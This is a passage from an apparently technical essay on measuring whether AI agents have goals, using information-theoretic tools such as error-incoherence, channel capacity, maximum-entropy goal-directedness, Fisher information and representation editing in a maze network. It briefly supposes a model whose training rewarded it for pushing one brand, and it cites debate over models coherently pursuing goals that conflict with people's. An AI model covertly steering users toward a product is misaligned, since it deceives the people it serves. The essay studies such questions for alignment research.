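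They conclude that advanced AI systems working on complex tasks are more likely to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But they note that bias can come from a training objective that differs from what the developers intended. They believe their tasks were largely free of this problem, and they worry that it would be the main source of error where it exists, because more capable models should have less of every other kind of error. The model that prefers X could be such a case, if its training rewarded it for selling X.

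### The re-measurement

In a re-analysis published in October 2026, Graham and colleagues disputed both the measure and the trend with model size. On the multiple-choice tests behind the size results, each sample is a single letter. The formula combines the samples with a geometric mean, which puts almost all the weight on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias is close to zero, and the formula counts all the remaining error, however small, as variance.

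Graham and colleagues made up some results for a question with three options and scored them with the original code.

| Nine answers to the question | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1.000 |
| One correct, eight giving the same wrong answer | 0.125 |
| Four correct, three giving one wrong answer and two giving the other | 0.997 |
| Three for each option | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine scores higher than one that answers evenly at random.

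Across a whole test, the incoherence score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Consider ten questions with ten samples each. A weak model gives the same wrong answer every time to five questions and answers the other five correctly eight times in ten. It has 60 wrong answers, of which ten differ from its usual answer, so it scores about 0.17. A stronger model always gets the first five right and answers the others correctly nine times in ten. It has five wrong answers, all of which differ from its usual answer, so it scores 1. The stronger model's score is six times as high, even though it departs from its usual answer half as often.

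Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to three model families: the entropy of the answers, how often two answers to the same question disagree, how often an answer differs from the most common one, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of a general-knowledge test, all four were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest. The result was the same on a science test.

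This is strong evidence that the multiple-choice results don't show larger models behaving less consistently. The re-analysis compared models by size, so it doesn't settle whether longer reasoning makes them less consistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the original experiments don't settle this either. Even among attempts at the same question, a model may reason for longer because it has become confused, in which case the reasoning didn't cause the inconsistency.

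When a model's total error is tiny, the share due to variance is also weak evidence about its goals, and better statistics would not change that. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong user called RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, but he sees no reason to conclude that it will not coherently pursue goals that conflict with his. He adds that a rock would count as extremely coherent. A commenter under the post, apparently one of the study's authors, accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment.

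### Consistency across tasks

Repeated samples of one task can't show whether an agent behaves similarly on different tasks. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (August 2026), Banerjee and Raichura compared consistency within and across tasks, using 9,191 attempts by six AI agents to fix software problems. They described each attempt by twelve features, such as its length, its error rate and the share of steps spent editing files. They then trained a model to predict success from these features and calculated how much each feature contributed to each prediction. They measured consistency as the average similarity between these profiles of contributions, with a maximum of 1.

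An agent built on Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.348 in comparisons between attempts at the same problem, but only 0.071 across all problems. Two agents built on smaller Llama models showed the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.807 within problems and 0.833 across them. An agent can therefore approach one problem in much the same way each time without having a recognisable approach across problems. Success rates do not explain the difference, since the largest Llama agent solved 26% of its problems and GPT-4o, which scored 0.814 across problems, solved 25%, though that comparison includes only 116 attempts by GPT-4o.

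The size of the gap between agents is less certain. The Llama agents all used the same harness, so the harness may account for part of the gap. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the twelve features directly, instead of how much each feature contributed to the predictions, the Llama agents were no longer clearly separated from the others.

A low score across tasks also doesn't mean that an agent lacks a persistent goal. An agent whose goal is always to fix the software problem it is given may need to search through files for one problem and rewrite a single line for another. A thermostat set to 21 °C would also score low, because it keeps the heating off every day in July and on for much of every day in January.

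## Whose distribution over goals should be used?

All the ensembles so far came with their probabilities already chosen. For a real agent, several distributions over its possible goals may be reasonable, and they can give very different amounts of information for the same behaviour.

Suppose a shopper gets one recommendation from either a model that always recommends brand X or an ordinary model that recommends X half the time. The table shows how much information the recommendation gives about which kind of model made it, under five distributions.

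| Source of the distribution | Probability that the model prefers X | Information in one answer |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper's belief | 10% | 0.093 bits |
| The belief of the developer, who trained the model to prefer X | 100% | 0 bits |
| The share of such models among those in use | 1% | 0.0099 bits |
| Equal weight for each kind | 50% | 0.311 bits |
| Whatever mix gives the most information | 60% | 0.322 bits |

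### Beliefs and frequencies

An observer's degrees of belief are the natural choice if the question is how much that observer should expect to learn. They also exist when there is only one system to study, because a person can be unsure about a single model. But nobody can check them by examining the model. The shopper and the developer can report different amounts of information even if they agree completely about how each kind of model behaves.

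Frequencies in a population are easier to check. If one model in a hundred prefers X, anyone with access to the models can confirm this by counting. The calculated information is the average amount that observers who know these frequencies would learn per case, over many cases.

But a model belongs to many populations, such as the models on sale today, the versions one company has released, or the models trained by one method. If a company runs a million identical copies of one model, the goal never varies across that population, so the information is zero. Frequencies can also change for reasons unrelated to the model under study. If ordinary models became so common that only one model in a thousand preferred X, the information in an answer would fall from 0.0099 bits to about 0.001, although every model behaved as before.

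### Equal weights

Most of the experiments described earlier made every candidate goal equally likely. When the experimenter draws the goals at random with equal chances, these weights are the frequencies of the goals in the experiment. Otherwise they are a convention, which is convenient because two researchers with the same list of goals and the same data will get the same answer.

The convention moves all the difficulty into choosing which goals to list. Splitting the agents that want right into door-seekers and window-seekers lowered the information, even though no agent's behaviour changed. Adding candidates can raise it. The thermostats in the block of flats have four equally likely set points and 2 bits of goal information. If the list also includes −40 °C and 90 °C, which no dial in the building can reach, and a day of readings would identify those set points too, the figure rises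 to log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.

### The most informative distribution

Channel capacity is the mutual information under whichever distribution over the goals makes it largest. Calculating it requires neither beliefs about the goals nor their frequencies, and no observer can expect to learn more than this amount, whatever their prior over the list. For the two kinds of shopping model, the capacity is log₂ (5/4), or 0.322 bits, which *Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (2017) gives for a channel with the same probabilities.

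Capacity also has a meaning that doesn't start from a distribution over goals. Suppose a clerk has to store a model's recommendations in as few binary digits as possible. An efficient code has short labels for answers that the clerk expects and long labels for surprising ones. If the clerk gives answer b a probability of Q(b), the ideal length is −log₂ Q(b) digits. (Real labels have whole numbers of digits, but a clerk who encodes many answers together can get very close to this average.)

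A clerk who knows the model's goal g can use its true distribution P_g. Using some other distribution Q requires, on average, D(P_g‖Q) extra digits per answer. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) explains this excess, known as redundancy.

| Probability the clerk gives to X | Extra digits per answer if the model prefers X | Extra digits per answer if the model is ordinary |
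|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.415 | 0.208 |
| 80% | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| 90% | 0.152 | 0.737 |

A clerk who wants to limit the damage in the worst case should choose 80%. Any other choice makes one of the two penalties larger. The penalty at 80% is 0.322 digits, the same number as the capacity, and this is true in general:

min over Q of [ max over g of D(P_g‖Q) ] = max over p of I(G;B),

where p is the distribution over goals. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits this result to Gallager and Ryabko.

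The proof is short. For any p with mixture M, the clerk's average penalty is

Σ p(g) D(P_g‖Q) = I(G;B) + D(M‖Q).

The worst penalty is at least the average penalty, which is at least I(G;B) because divergence is never negative. This holds for every distribution over goals, so no code can have a worst penalty below the capacity. The clerk achieves a worst penalty equal to the capacity by setting Q to the mixture from the most informative distribution. If some goal still had a penalty above the capacity, giving that goal slightly more weight would increase the mutual information, which is already at its maximum.

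*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* describes capacity as the "radius" of the family of distributions. In the example, the 80/20 mixture is the centre, and both kinds of model lie 0.322 bits from it. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) cites a stronger theorem by Merhav and Feder, which implies that the code with the best worst case is also nearly optimal for most of the other sources.

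The same equality applies to prediction. In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024), a learner predicts T observations without knowing the parameter that governs them. Given a prior over the parameter, the smallest average avoidable error per observation is the mutual information divided by T. In the worst case, it is the capacity divided by T. According to the paper, bounding the capacity may not be feasible for complex problems.

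These are good reasons to report capacity, but not to believe that goals follow the distribution that achieves it. *Universal Coding on Infinite Alphabets* (2008) calls such a prior "least favorable" because it makes the clerk's task as hard as possible. The distribution also depends on how many observations one plans to make. For one recommendation, the most informative mix has 60% of models preferring X, while for ten recommendations from the same model it is almost exactly half and half. A belief about a model should not depend on how many questions one plans to ask it. Similarly, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat the distribution that achieves empowerment, which is also a capacity, as a way to score a situation, not as a prediction of what a person will do in it.

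Capacity still depends on the list of candidates. Adding a third kind of model that always recommends brand Y raises the capacity from 0.322 bits to 1 bit. The most informative distribution then gives half the weight to each of the two extreme kinds and none to ordinary models, even though ordinary models may be by far the most common. If the list has only one goal, the clerk uses that goal's own distribution and incurs no penalty, so the capacity is zero.

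Feder and Merhav offer a partial remedy for long lists in *Hierarchical Universal Coding*. They sort the possible sources into classes and give each class a prior probability. If the data allow an observer to tell the classes apart efficiently, the best attainable penalty is the capacity of the class that contains the true source, plus the negative logarithm of that class's probability. A researcher could put likely goals in one small class and unlikely ones in another. The penalty for a likely goal would then stay small even if the other class were enormous. A class with a probability of one eighth would add 3 bits to the penalty for the whole record, which is negligible per observation if the record is long. But somebody still has to choose the classes and their probabilities, and the calculation leaves out any goal that isn't in one of the classes.

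The choice of distribution should depend on the question. Use of an observer's beliefs is appropriate for measuring what that observer will learn, frequencies for measuring how much differences in goals matter in an existing population, and the capacity-achieving distribution for finding the most that anyone could expect to learn from a given list of goals. Equal weights have a separate use only when someone has assigned the goals that way. The number of bits means little without the list of goals and their weights.

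### Doesn't everyone have a distribution already?

A Bayesian, who uses probabilities to express degrees of belief, can object that a fixed goal never carries zero information in practice. Anyone who investigates an agent's goal is unsure what it is, and that uncertainty is a distribution over goals, so the goal itself doesn't have to vary. The total energy of one sealed box of gas doesn't vary either, yet Wentworth treats it as information about the gas next week, and he attributes the probabilities to the observer's limited access to the box. It would be odd to accept this reasoning for energy and reject it for goals.

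The objection is right that uncertainty about a fixed goal is enough to make the information positive. This agrees with the theorem, which requires the goal to vary across the ensemble, because the ensemble here is the set of possibilities the observer considers. The number now has a different meaning: how much the observer expects to learn.

In the single house, the thermostat is fixed at 21 °C. A new tenant thinks that 17, 19, 21 and 23 °C are equally likely, a guest has heard that the set point is either 21 or 23 °C and considers both equally likely, and the electrician who installed the thermostat knows that it is 21 °C. If a day of readings identifies the set point, the readings give the tenant 2 bits of information about it, the guest 1 bit and the electrician 0 bits. All three figures can be correct because each depends on the person's initial uncertainty as well as on the thermostat.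 It would therefore be wrong to say that the thermostat's goal "contains 2 bits" without specifying for whom.

The same applies to information shared over time. Before seeing any readings, the tenant expects January's to help predict December's. The two sets share 2 bits of information, entirely because the tenant doesn't know the set point. Once January's readings have revealed it, December's carry no further information about the goal, even though the thermostat has worked the same way throughout. A persistent goal can therefore make early behaviour useful for predicting later behaviour to an observer who doesn't know the goal, but not to one who does.

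An expectation can also be badly wrong. Suppose another tenant is 97% sure that the thermostat is set to 19 °C and gives the other three settings 1% each, and so expects to learn only 0.24 bits. If the readings then show 21 °C, the tenant's new belief diverges from the old one by log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. A low figure for goal information may therefore reflect confidence in the wrong goal.

The same is true of the energy of the gas, because someone who has already measured it exactly learns nothing more about it by observing the gas next week. So the objection refutes the claim that a fixed goal can never be informative, but it doesn't show that the information is a property of the agent. Whether an auditor can defend a particular numerical prior is a separate problem.

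### Traits that do not vary

Geneticists have long argued over a similar quantity, heritability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the proportion of a trait's variation in a population that is due to genes, calculated as the genetic variance divided by the total variance.

If a field of genetically identical plants varies in height only because some get more water, the heritability of height is zero, even though the plants need their genes to grow. If the plants are also all the same height, the total variance is zero, so heritability is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The mutual information between genes and height is zero in both fields, so it doesn't distinguish them as heritability does. Neither quantity measures how strongly genes affect height.

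Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, criticized reading such figures as measures of causation. If one man mixes mortar and another lays bricks, he wrote, it would be absurd to measure their relative contributions to the wall by the volumes of mortar and brick. Geneticists avoid this absurdity by studying differences from the average. Lewontin objected that this tacitly replaces the original question with a different one, whose answer applies only to the population under study at the time.

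In his main example, the genetic variance of a trait may be small because genes have little effect on it, or because the population is uniform at the places in the genome that strongly affect it. An analysis of variance can't distinguish these cases. Similarly, goal information is zero both when every goal produces the same behaviour and when there is only one goal.

Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, a table that lists the trait each genotype produces in each environment. The distribution of environments matters as well as the distribution of genotypes. He plotted the trait against temperature for two genotypes whose lines cross, so neither is better overall. In a population that lives mostly in the cold, one would look consistently superior. The flats had a simpler version of this problem, since their heating record identified the set points only in winter.

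For an agent, the equivalent of a norm of reaction is a table of how it would behave with each goal in each environment. The table contains no probabilities over goals, so readers can use it to calculate the goal information for any distribution they choose. Because the table cannot be recovered from a single figure in bits, it is better to report the table when researchers can obtain it. For an agent with one fixed goal, however, they can observe only the entries for that goal.

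Lewontin also warned against using heritability to predict what an intervention could achieve. A trait with a heritability of 1 might change completely after a simple change of environment. He pointed out that if this were impossible, inborn errors of metabolism would be incurable.

### Causal specificity

Philosophers of biology have had the same argument in terms of mutual information itself. They ask whether biologists have good reason to single out DNA among the many causes of a protein. One proposal is that DNA is a more specific cause than the others because it allows finer control. Similarly, a dimmer is more specific than an on/off switch because it can set a light to many levels.

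Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) showed in *Measuring Causal Specificity* that causal specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. They measure it as the mutual information between the cause and its effect when somebody sets the cause from outside. Setting the cause this way removes coincidental correlations but does not determine how often to choose each state.

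Woodward's 2010 account covers every state a cause could take, which suggests giving all the states equal probability, the maximum-entropy choice. In 2007, Waters emphasised causes that actually differ within a population. According to Ferreira Ruiz's summary of Waters's account, a cause is specific if altering it in many ways would also alter the effect in many ways.

The choice of distribution can reverse the result. Fruit fly cells can splice (cut and rejoin) the transcript of one gene, DSCAM, in 38,016 ways, each of which can lead to a different protein. Griffiths and colleagues compared splicing with DNA as a cause of the differences between neurons in a fly's brain. Splicing scored log₂ 38,016, or 15.2 bits. DNA scored 0 bits, because they assumed that all the neurons had the same sequence. The sequence is a fixed cause in that brain, like the set point in the single house, but none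 of those proteins could be made without it.

For a group of about 100 vertebrate genes with roughly 150 splice variants each, splicing scored 7.2 bits and DNA scored 6.6. DNA's score rose because the population now contained different genes.

In *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, Weber accepts the measure but rejects both distributions. He argues that actual frequencies depend so much on context that systematic comparison is difficult, and that Griffiths and colleagues didn't really use them, since for lack of data they treated all the splice variants as equally common. He rejects equal weights over everything physically possible because they admit "mad" possibilities, such as a genetic code that changes after every step of building a protein.

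Weber would count only relevant potential variation, meaning states that natural processes could produce with non-negligible probability and that would let the rest of the organism go on working normally. Ordinary point mutations meet both conditions, so DNA can count as a specific cause even in a population where it does not vary. He argues that counting unrealised possibilities does not make splicing a more specific cause, because altered splicing enzymes would no longer recognise the signals in the existing transcript, and splicing would stop.

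Weber's test also looks like the most promising way to list the goals. A candidate would be relevant if the process that made the agent could plausibly have given it that goal, and if the agent would otherwise work as it does now. Any setting on the dial would pass, but the set points of −40 °C and 90 °C would fail. The test requires judgement, and it narrows the list without setting the weight of each goal. Griffiths and colleagues insist that any standard of relevance must apply equally strictly to every cause being compared. For instance, someone comparing a model's goals with its writing style can't count every conceivable goal while counting only the styles already in use.

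### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

If goal information depends on the observer, natural abstractions might depend on the observer too. Martín Soto raised a version of this worry with Wentworth in a published conversation. He suggested that pressure is a useful summary of a gas only because people care about large-scale patterns, and that it would be useless to someone who cared about the exact position of one particle.

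Wentworth disagreed, arguing that pressure, volume and temperature summarise all the information the gas's current state gives about its state much later, including the later position of any one particle. He allowed an exception for a person who cares only about, say, the tenth digit of that position. That person can't predict the digit better than by guessing, so the best summary for them is an empty one.

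Soto wasn't persuaded, because pressure carries essentially no information about a given particle's position and so doesn't help someone who sorts the states of the gas by that position. Wentworth answered that observers' instruments determine which states they can distinguish, so observers can choose only which observations to discard. Because the gas is chaotic, predicting the particle's position requires extremely precise measurements.

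Soto concluded that abstractions depend on the observer, since an observer with different senses would start from different observations and might arrive at different summaries. They might also depend on the observer's goals, if a summary has to serve only one question. Wentworth agreed, but he didn't think this would matter much for capable agents. An agent that learns its goal only later, like a player who learns the winning conditions halfway through a game, has reason to track many abstractions and to pick up new ones quickly. Soto added that people can't see infrared light but can build a thermal camera. He still thought that how far different observers converge was a quantitative question, and probably a subtle one.

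Soto's position implies that the usefulness of a goal, treated as an abstraction, depends on who is asking and what they want to know. The set point is a good summary for a tenant who wants to predict the heating bill. It doesn't help a tenant who only wants to know whether the boiler will fire during a heatwave, and it adds nothing for the electrician. Soto mentioned that averaging over observers could remove this dependence, but expected "on average" to be tricky to define. For goal information, that average would need a distribution over observers, each of whom already has a distribution over goals.

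Wentworth's position implies that capable observers who meet many agents will tend to arrive at the same concept of a goal, whatever the observers care about, because the concept helps predict agents in general. That is plausible, and it would explain why an electrician and a tenant can discuss the set point. But they can share the concept and still assign different probabilities to goals, and the number of bits depends on those probabilities.

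Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that one observer's summary can be translated into another's terms if the first summary is a natural latent, both summaries account for everything the observations share, and both observers assign the same probabilities to those observations. Observers with different priors over goals usually don't meet the last condition. For example, an observer who is certain that an agent wants to go right gives a 90% chance that its first move will be to the right, while one who thinks both goals are equally likely gives 50%.

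The two observers will come to agree if they keep watching. After nine moves to the right and one to the left, the second observer is practically certain that the agent wants right, and both now expect the next move to go right with 90% probability. From then on, the second observer can learn less than a millionth of a bit about the goal from further moves, and the first can learn nothing.

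## What can be learned about a single system whose goal never changes?

An investigator often has only one system to study, such as the thermostat in a single house or one deployed AI model. Its goal never varies, and the investigator may have no good reason to choose one prior over goals rather than another. Some quantities can still be nonzero because they compare the system with something other than an ensemble of goals.

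### Divergence from a reference behaviour

The divergence D(P‖Q) compares the system's behaviour P with any reference behaviour Q. Calculating it doesn't require probabilities for goals, but somebody has to choose Q. The table gives four values for the same agent, which moves right nine times in ten.

| Reference | Divergence per move |
|---|---|
| An agent that moves left nine times in ten | 2.54 bits |
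| An agent that picks a direction at random | 0.531 bits |
| An agent that moves right eight times in ten | 0.053 bits |
| An agent that moves right nine times in ten | 0 bits |

Each value is the average evidence that one move provides against the reference. After 100 moves, an observer would have about 53 bits of evidence that the agent isn't moving at random, but only about 5.3 bits (odds of roughly 40 to 1) that it isn't the agent that moves right eight times in ten.

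The last row shows the comparison used to calculate goal information when there is only one goal, which gives zero. Using a reference from outside the ensemble avoids this result.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A divergence of 0.531 bits from random choice shows that the moves follow a pattern, but not that the pattern serves a goal. To separate the two, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It measures how much we can improve our predictions of one policy by assuming that the agent pursues one particular utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a value. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

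The main example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. The mouse knows where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. To calculate the score, we first find the most random policy that achieves each possible average utility. These policies range from always avoiding the cheese, through tossing a coin, to always taking it, so the method doesn't assume that the mouse is competent. We then pick the policy that best predicts the mouse's behaviour, which here is the one that approaches the cheese 80% of the time. Its average natural log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

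If π is the agent's policy and q ranges over the predictions, we can rewrite the definition as

MEG = D(π‖random) − min over q of D(π‖q).

The first term is the divergence from random choice. The second subtracts the part of that divergence that the goal doesn't predict. For example, a mouse that always turns right diverges from random choice by 1 bit per move. But it finds the cheese only half the time, and no policy based on wanting or avoiding cheese predicts its moves better than a coin toss. The second term is therefore also 1 bit, so the score is zero.

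For the agent that moves right nine times in ten, with a utility of +1 for right and −1 for left, the score is 0.531 bits. This equals the goal information in the balanced ensemble, because the average behaviour there happens to be an even split between right and left. But the score is the same in the single-goal ensemble, because the score's reference doesn't depend on other agents.

The measure depends on how often the agent meets each situation. If the cheese were always on the right, the mouse that always turns right would score 1 bit instead of zero. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if one early difference leads them to different parts of the environment. If nothing the agent does affects the utility, the score is always zero. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine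 a mouse that may be looking for cheese where there is none. Like the thermostats in the heatwave, it could have a goal that its behaviour doesn't reveal.

When the investigator doesn't know the utility function, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of functions. Taking a maximum requires a list of possible goals, but still no distribution over them. If the list includes every preference an agent could have about its own actions, any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum possible score. We would therefore learn little about a language model from this measure if the only outcome considered were the text it writes.

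The goal that best fits a system's behaviour may also not be the one that produced it. In one experiment, agents on a four-by-ten grid had to reach a goal region in a corner without being blown onto a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the region's sides from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the true goal fell because more policies did well, but its highest score across all goals stayed high. The optimal agent headed for the nearest squares of the region, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal better than the one it was optimal for.

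One of their theorems applies when an agent's decisions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. The agent's score for the best-fitting goal about tomorrow is then at least as high as its score for the best-fitting goal about next week. An investigator can therefore find evidence of a goal about next week without waiting until then, provided they measure every part of tomorrow's state through which the agent could affect next week.

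### Better references than random choice

Random choice is a poor reference for systems with many possible actions. Suppose one in 2¹⁰⁰ random strings of characters recommends brand X, and we give a utility of +1 to any text that recommends X. A model that always recommends X then scores 100 bits, while an ordinary model that recommends it half the time scores 49. Both scores come almost entirely from writing intelligible text. If we instead use the ordinary model as the reference and consider only whether the text recommends X, the model that always recommends X diverges from it by 1 bit.

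Another possible reference is the best available policy. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B to find the shortest route to a goal square on grids that varied in size and number of walls. They measured how far its behaviour was from the optimal policy using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a variant of Kullback-Leibler divergence that stays finite even when the agent takes an action that the optimal policy never takes. The divergence was greater on larger grids and on grids with more walls.

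An agent can fall short of an optimal policy because it lacks either the goal or the ability. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these failures may have come from a mistaken map, although a wrong move can also be right on an inaccurate map by luck.

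*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what the agent could achieve by using its capabilities fully. For instance, building a tower of a given height requires measuring blocks, so investigators first test how accurately the agent measures them. A score of 1 means the agent fully uses its capabilities and 0 means random performance, so an agent can score 1 on a task it often fails. A score above 1 would mean the investigators had underestimated the agent's capabilities.

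These measures use a stated goal, whereas Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy looks as if it was optimised for any goal. They compare picking a policy at random with picking a random reward function and then a nearly optimal policy for it. Their score is the probability of the observed policy under the second method divided by its probability under the first. This also works for a single policy, but it reintroduces a distribution over goals, because somebody has to decide how likely each reward function is.

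### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how sensitive behaviour is to a small change in a parameter. If P_θ(B) is the probability of behaviour B when the parameter is θ, then

F(θ) = average of [ d/dθ ln P_θ(B) ]²,

where the average is over the behaviour of an agent with parameter θ. The agent has only one value of θ, but the derivative needs a family of possible agents with slightly different values.

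Suppose the strength of an agent's preference for going right is θ, and it moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), known as a logistic rule. An agent that moves right nine times in ten has θ = ln 9, or 2.20. For this rule, the derivative is 0.1 when the agent moves right and −0.9 when it moves left, so

F = 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 per action.

After M independent actions, the standard error of a good estimate of θ is about 1/√(MF). The factor 1/√F is the constant missing from the 1/√M in Crutchfield and Marzen's random coin example. After 100 actions, the standard error is 1/√9, or about 0.33. A typical 95% interval for θ runs from about 1.5 to 2.9, which corresponds to moving right between 82% and 95% of the time. The investigator learns this from one agent, without using a prior.

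For a small change δ, the divergence between agents with parameters θ and θ + δ is about ½Fδ² in natural-logarithm units, where F is the Fisher information. Fisher information therefore measures how an agent differs from its nearest neighbours in the family, rather than from a coin toss or an optimal policy.

A stronger preference can therefore be harder to measure. An agent that moves right 999 times in 1,000 has θ = 6.9 and a Fisher information of 0.001 per action. After 100 actions, the standard error of the estimate of θ is about 3.2. The observer would be nearly certain which way the agent wants to go but have little idea how strongly, because all agents with very strong preferences behave almost identically.

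The family also determines which questions the data can answer. Suppose a lamp is always lit on the right, and θ is the sum of two preferences, one for going right and one for going towards lamps. The investigator can estimate the sum from a hundred moves as accurately as before, but can't learn how it divides between the two preferences even from a million. The moves depend only on the sum, so the Fisher information about the division is zero. If the investigator puts the lamp on the left in half the trials, the moves in those trials depend on the difference between the preferences, and both become measurable. If the family didn't include a preference for lamps, the investigator would never notice the problem.

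Within a given family, we can also identify which features of a record matter without choosing a prior. For the logistic agent, the number of moves to the right is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once we know it, the probability of any particular order of moves doesn't depend on θ. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, show that a statistic is sufficient exactly when it keeps all the mutual information between parameter and data under every prior.

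### Algorithmic mutual information

Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, thought that Shannon's definition suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he didn't see how to apply it to a single novel. His alternative describes an individual object. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. The algorithmic mutual information between two stretches of a record, x and y, is

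I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

up to a constant that doesn't depend on x or y.

Suppose an agent sets 1,000 lamps to the same pattern every morning, and the pattern has no regularity that would allow a shorter description. A program that prints Monday's pattern must be about 1,000 bits long, and so must one that prints Friday's. A program that prints both can store the pattern once, so it also needs only about 1,000 bits. The two days therefore share about 1,000 bits of algorithmic information. But if every agent in the ensemble sets this same pattern, the Shannon mutual information between the two days is zero.

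The two results are compatible. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that the average algorithmic mutual information differs from Shannon's by at most about twice the complexity of the probability distribution. Shannon's measure treats the distribution as known. When every agent sets the same pattern, describing the distribution requires describing the pattern, which takes about 1,000 bits.

The measure is much less useful for simple goals. A record of a million moves by the agent that goes right nine times in ten has a complexity of about 469,000 bits, almost all due to the unpredictable order of the errors. Apart from their length, two such records share only the rule "right nine times in ten", which a very short program can express. A thermostat's set point of 21 °C would also take only a few bits. Both amounts are smaller than the uncertainty in the measure. Even a large amount of shared information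 wouldn't show that the shared pattern was a goal, since the lamps might be stuck.

The uncertainty arises because K depends on a reference machine, the computer or programming language that runs the programs. Any general-purpose language can simulate any other, so changing the language changes K(x) by at most a constant, the same for every x. The choice is therefore unimportant for very long records. But for any particular pattern, one could design a machine that produces it with a single short instruction. On that machine, the two mornings would share only a few bits, because the machine already contains the pattern, just as the electrician already knows the set point.

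No program can calculate K(x) for every x. A compression program gives an upper limit on K(x), because the decompressor and the compressed file together form a program that prints x. But I(x:y) adds two complexities and subtracts a third, so replacing all three with upper limits could make the result either too high or too low.

Although the formula for I(x:y) contains no probabilities, it has an ensemble built in. Imagine feeding the reference machine random bits from a fair coin. A given program of length n comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs are far more likely than long ones. The universal distribution follows this pattern by giving x the weight

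m(x) = 2^(−K(x)).

(The weights add up to less than 1, so strictly it isn't a full probability distribution.) If we substitute m into the definition, we get

I(x:y) = log₂ [ m(x,y) / (m(x) m(y)) ],

again up to a constant. This is the ratio inside Shannon's formula, calculated for a single pair instead of averaged over many. Instead of asking how often two stretches of behaviour occur together among agents, it asks how much more likely they are to come from one random program than from two separate ones. The 1,000 bits for the lamps mean that one program is more likely by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

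The universal distribution is an unusually broad prior. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that, for any distribution f a computer can calculate, m(x) is at least f(x) divided by a constant of about 2^(K(f)). It therefore gives some probability to every goal that a program could describe. But choosing a reference machine means choosing a prior, and we can't tell from one record which machine is right.

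### Changing the goal inside the system

An investigator with access to the system can also create the missing variation by changing the goal and watching what happens. If the investigator turns the thermostat's dial at random before each run, the set point becomes an ordinary goal variable.

Changing something outside a system can sometimes show whether its behaviour is goal-directed. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes how psychologists test this in rats by making a reward worthless or moving it. If the water in a maze is moved and a rat with little training stops going to the old place, psychologists take this as evidence that it represented the water as a goal. A rat that keeps going there may be following a habit, though the two rats could have behaved identically before the water was moved.

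Editing an internal representation is more direct, but the investigator has to find it first. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a neural network that had learned to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. An observer who saw the network only in the training mazes could not have told these two goals apart, just as an observer can't tell a preference for lamps from a preference for the right if the lamp is always on the right.

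About halfway through the network, the researchers found eleven channels, out of 128, whose activity followed the position of the cheese. While the network was solving one maze, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. At the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated, this changed the most likely move in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The same-place replacements are a control for how often the move changes for reasons other than the cheese's position.

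Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself redirected the network more reliably, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

This is good evidence that the channels help determine where the network goes, but it isn't clear that the edits changed its goal. A network whose goal is always cheese would also go somewhere else if an edit made it register the cheese in a different place. With a thermostat, one can change the heating by turning the dial or by warming the sensor, but only turning the dial changes the set point. To show that a representation is more like the dial than the sensor, one would have to make the network pursue something other than cheese while it still registered the cheese's location correctly.

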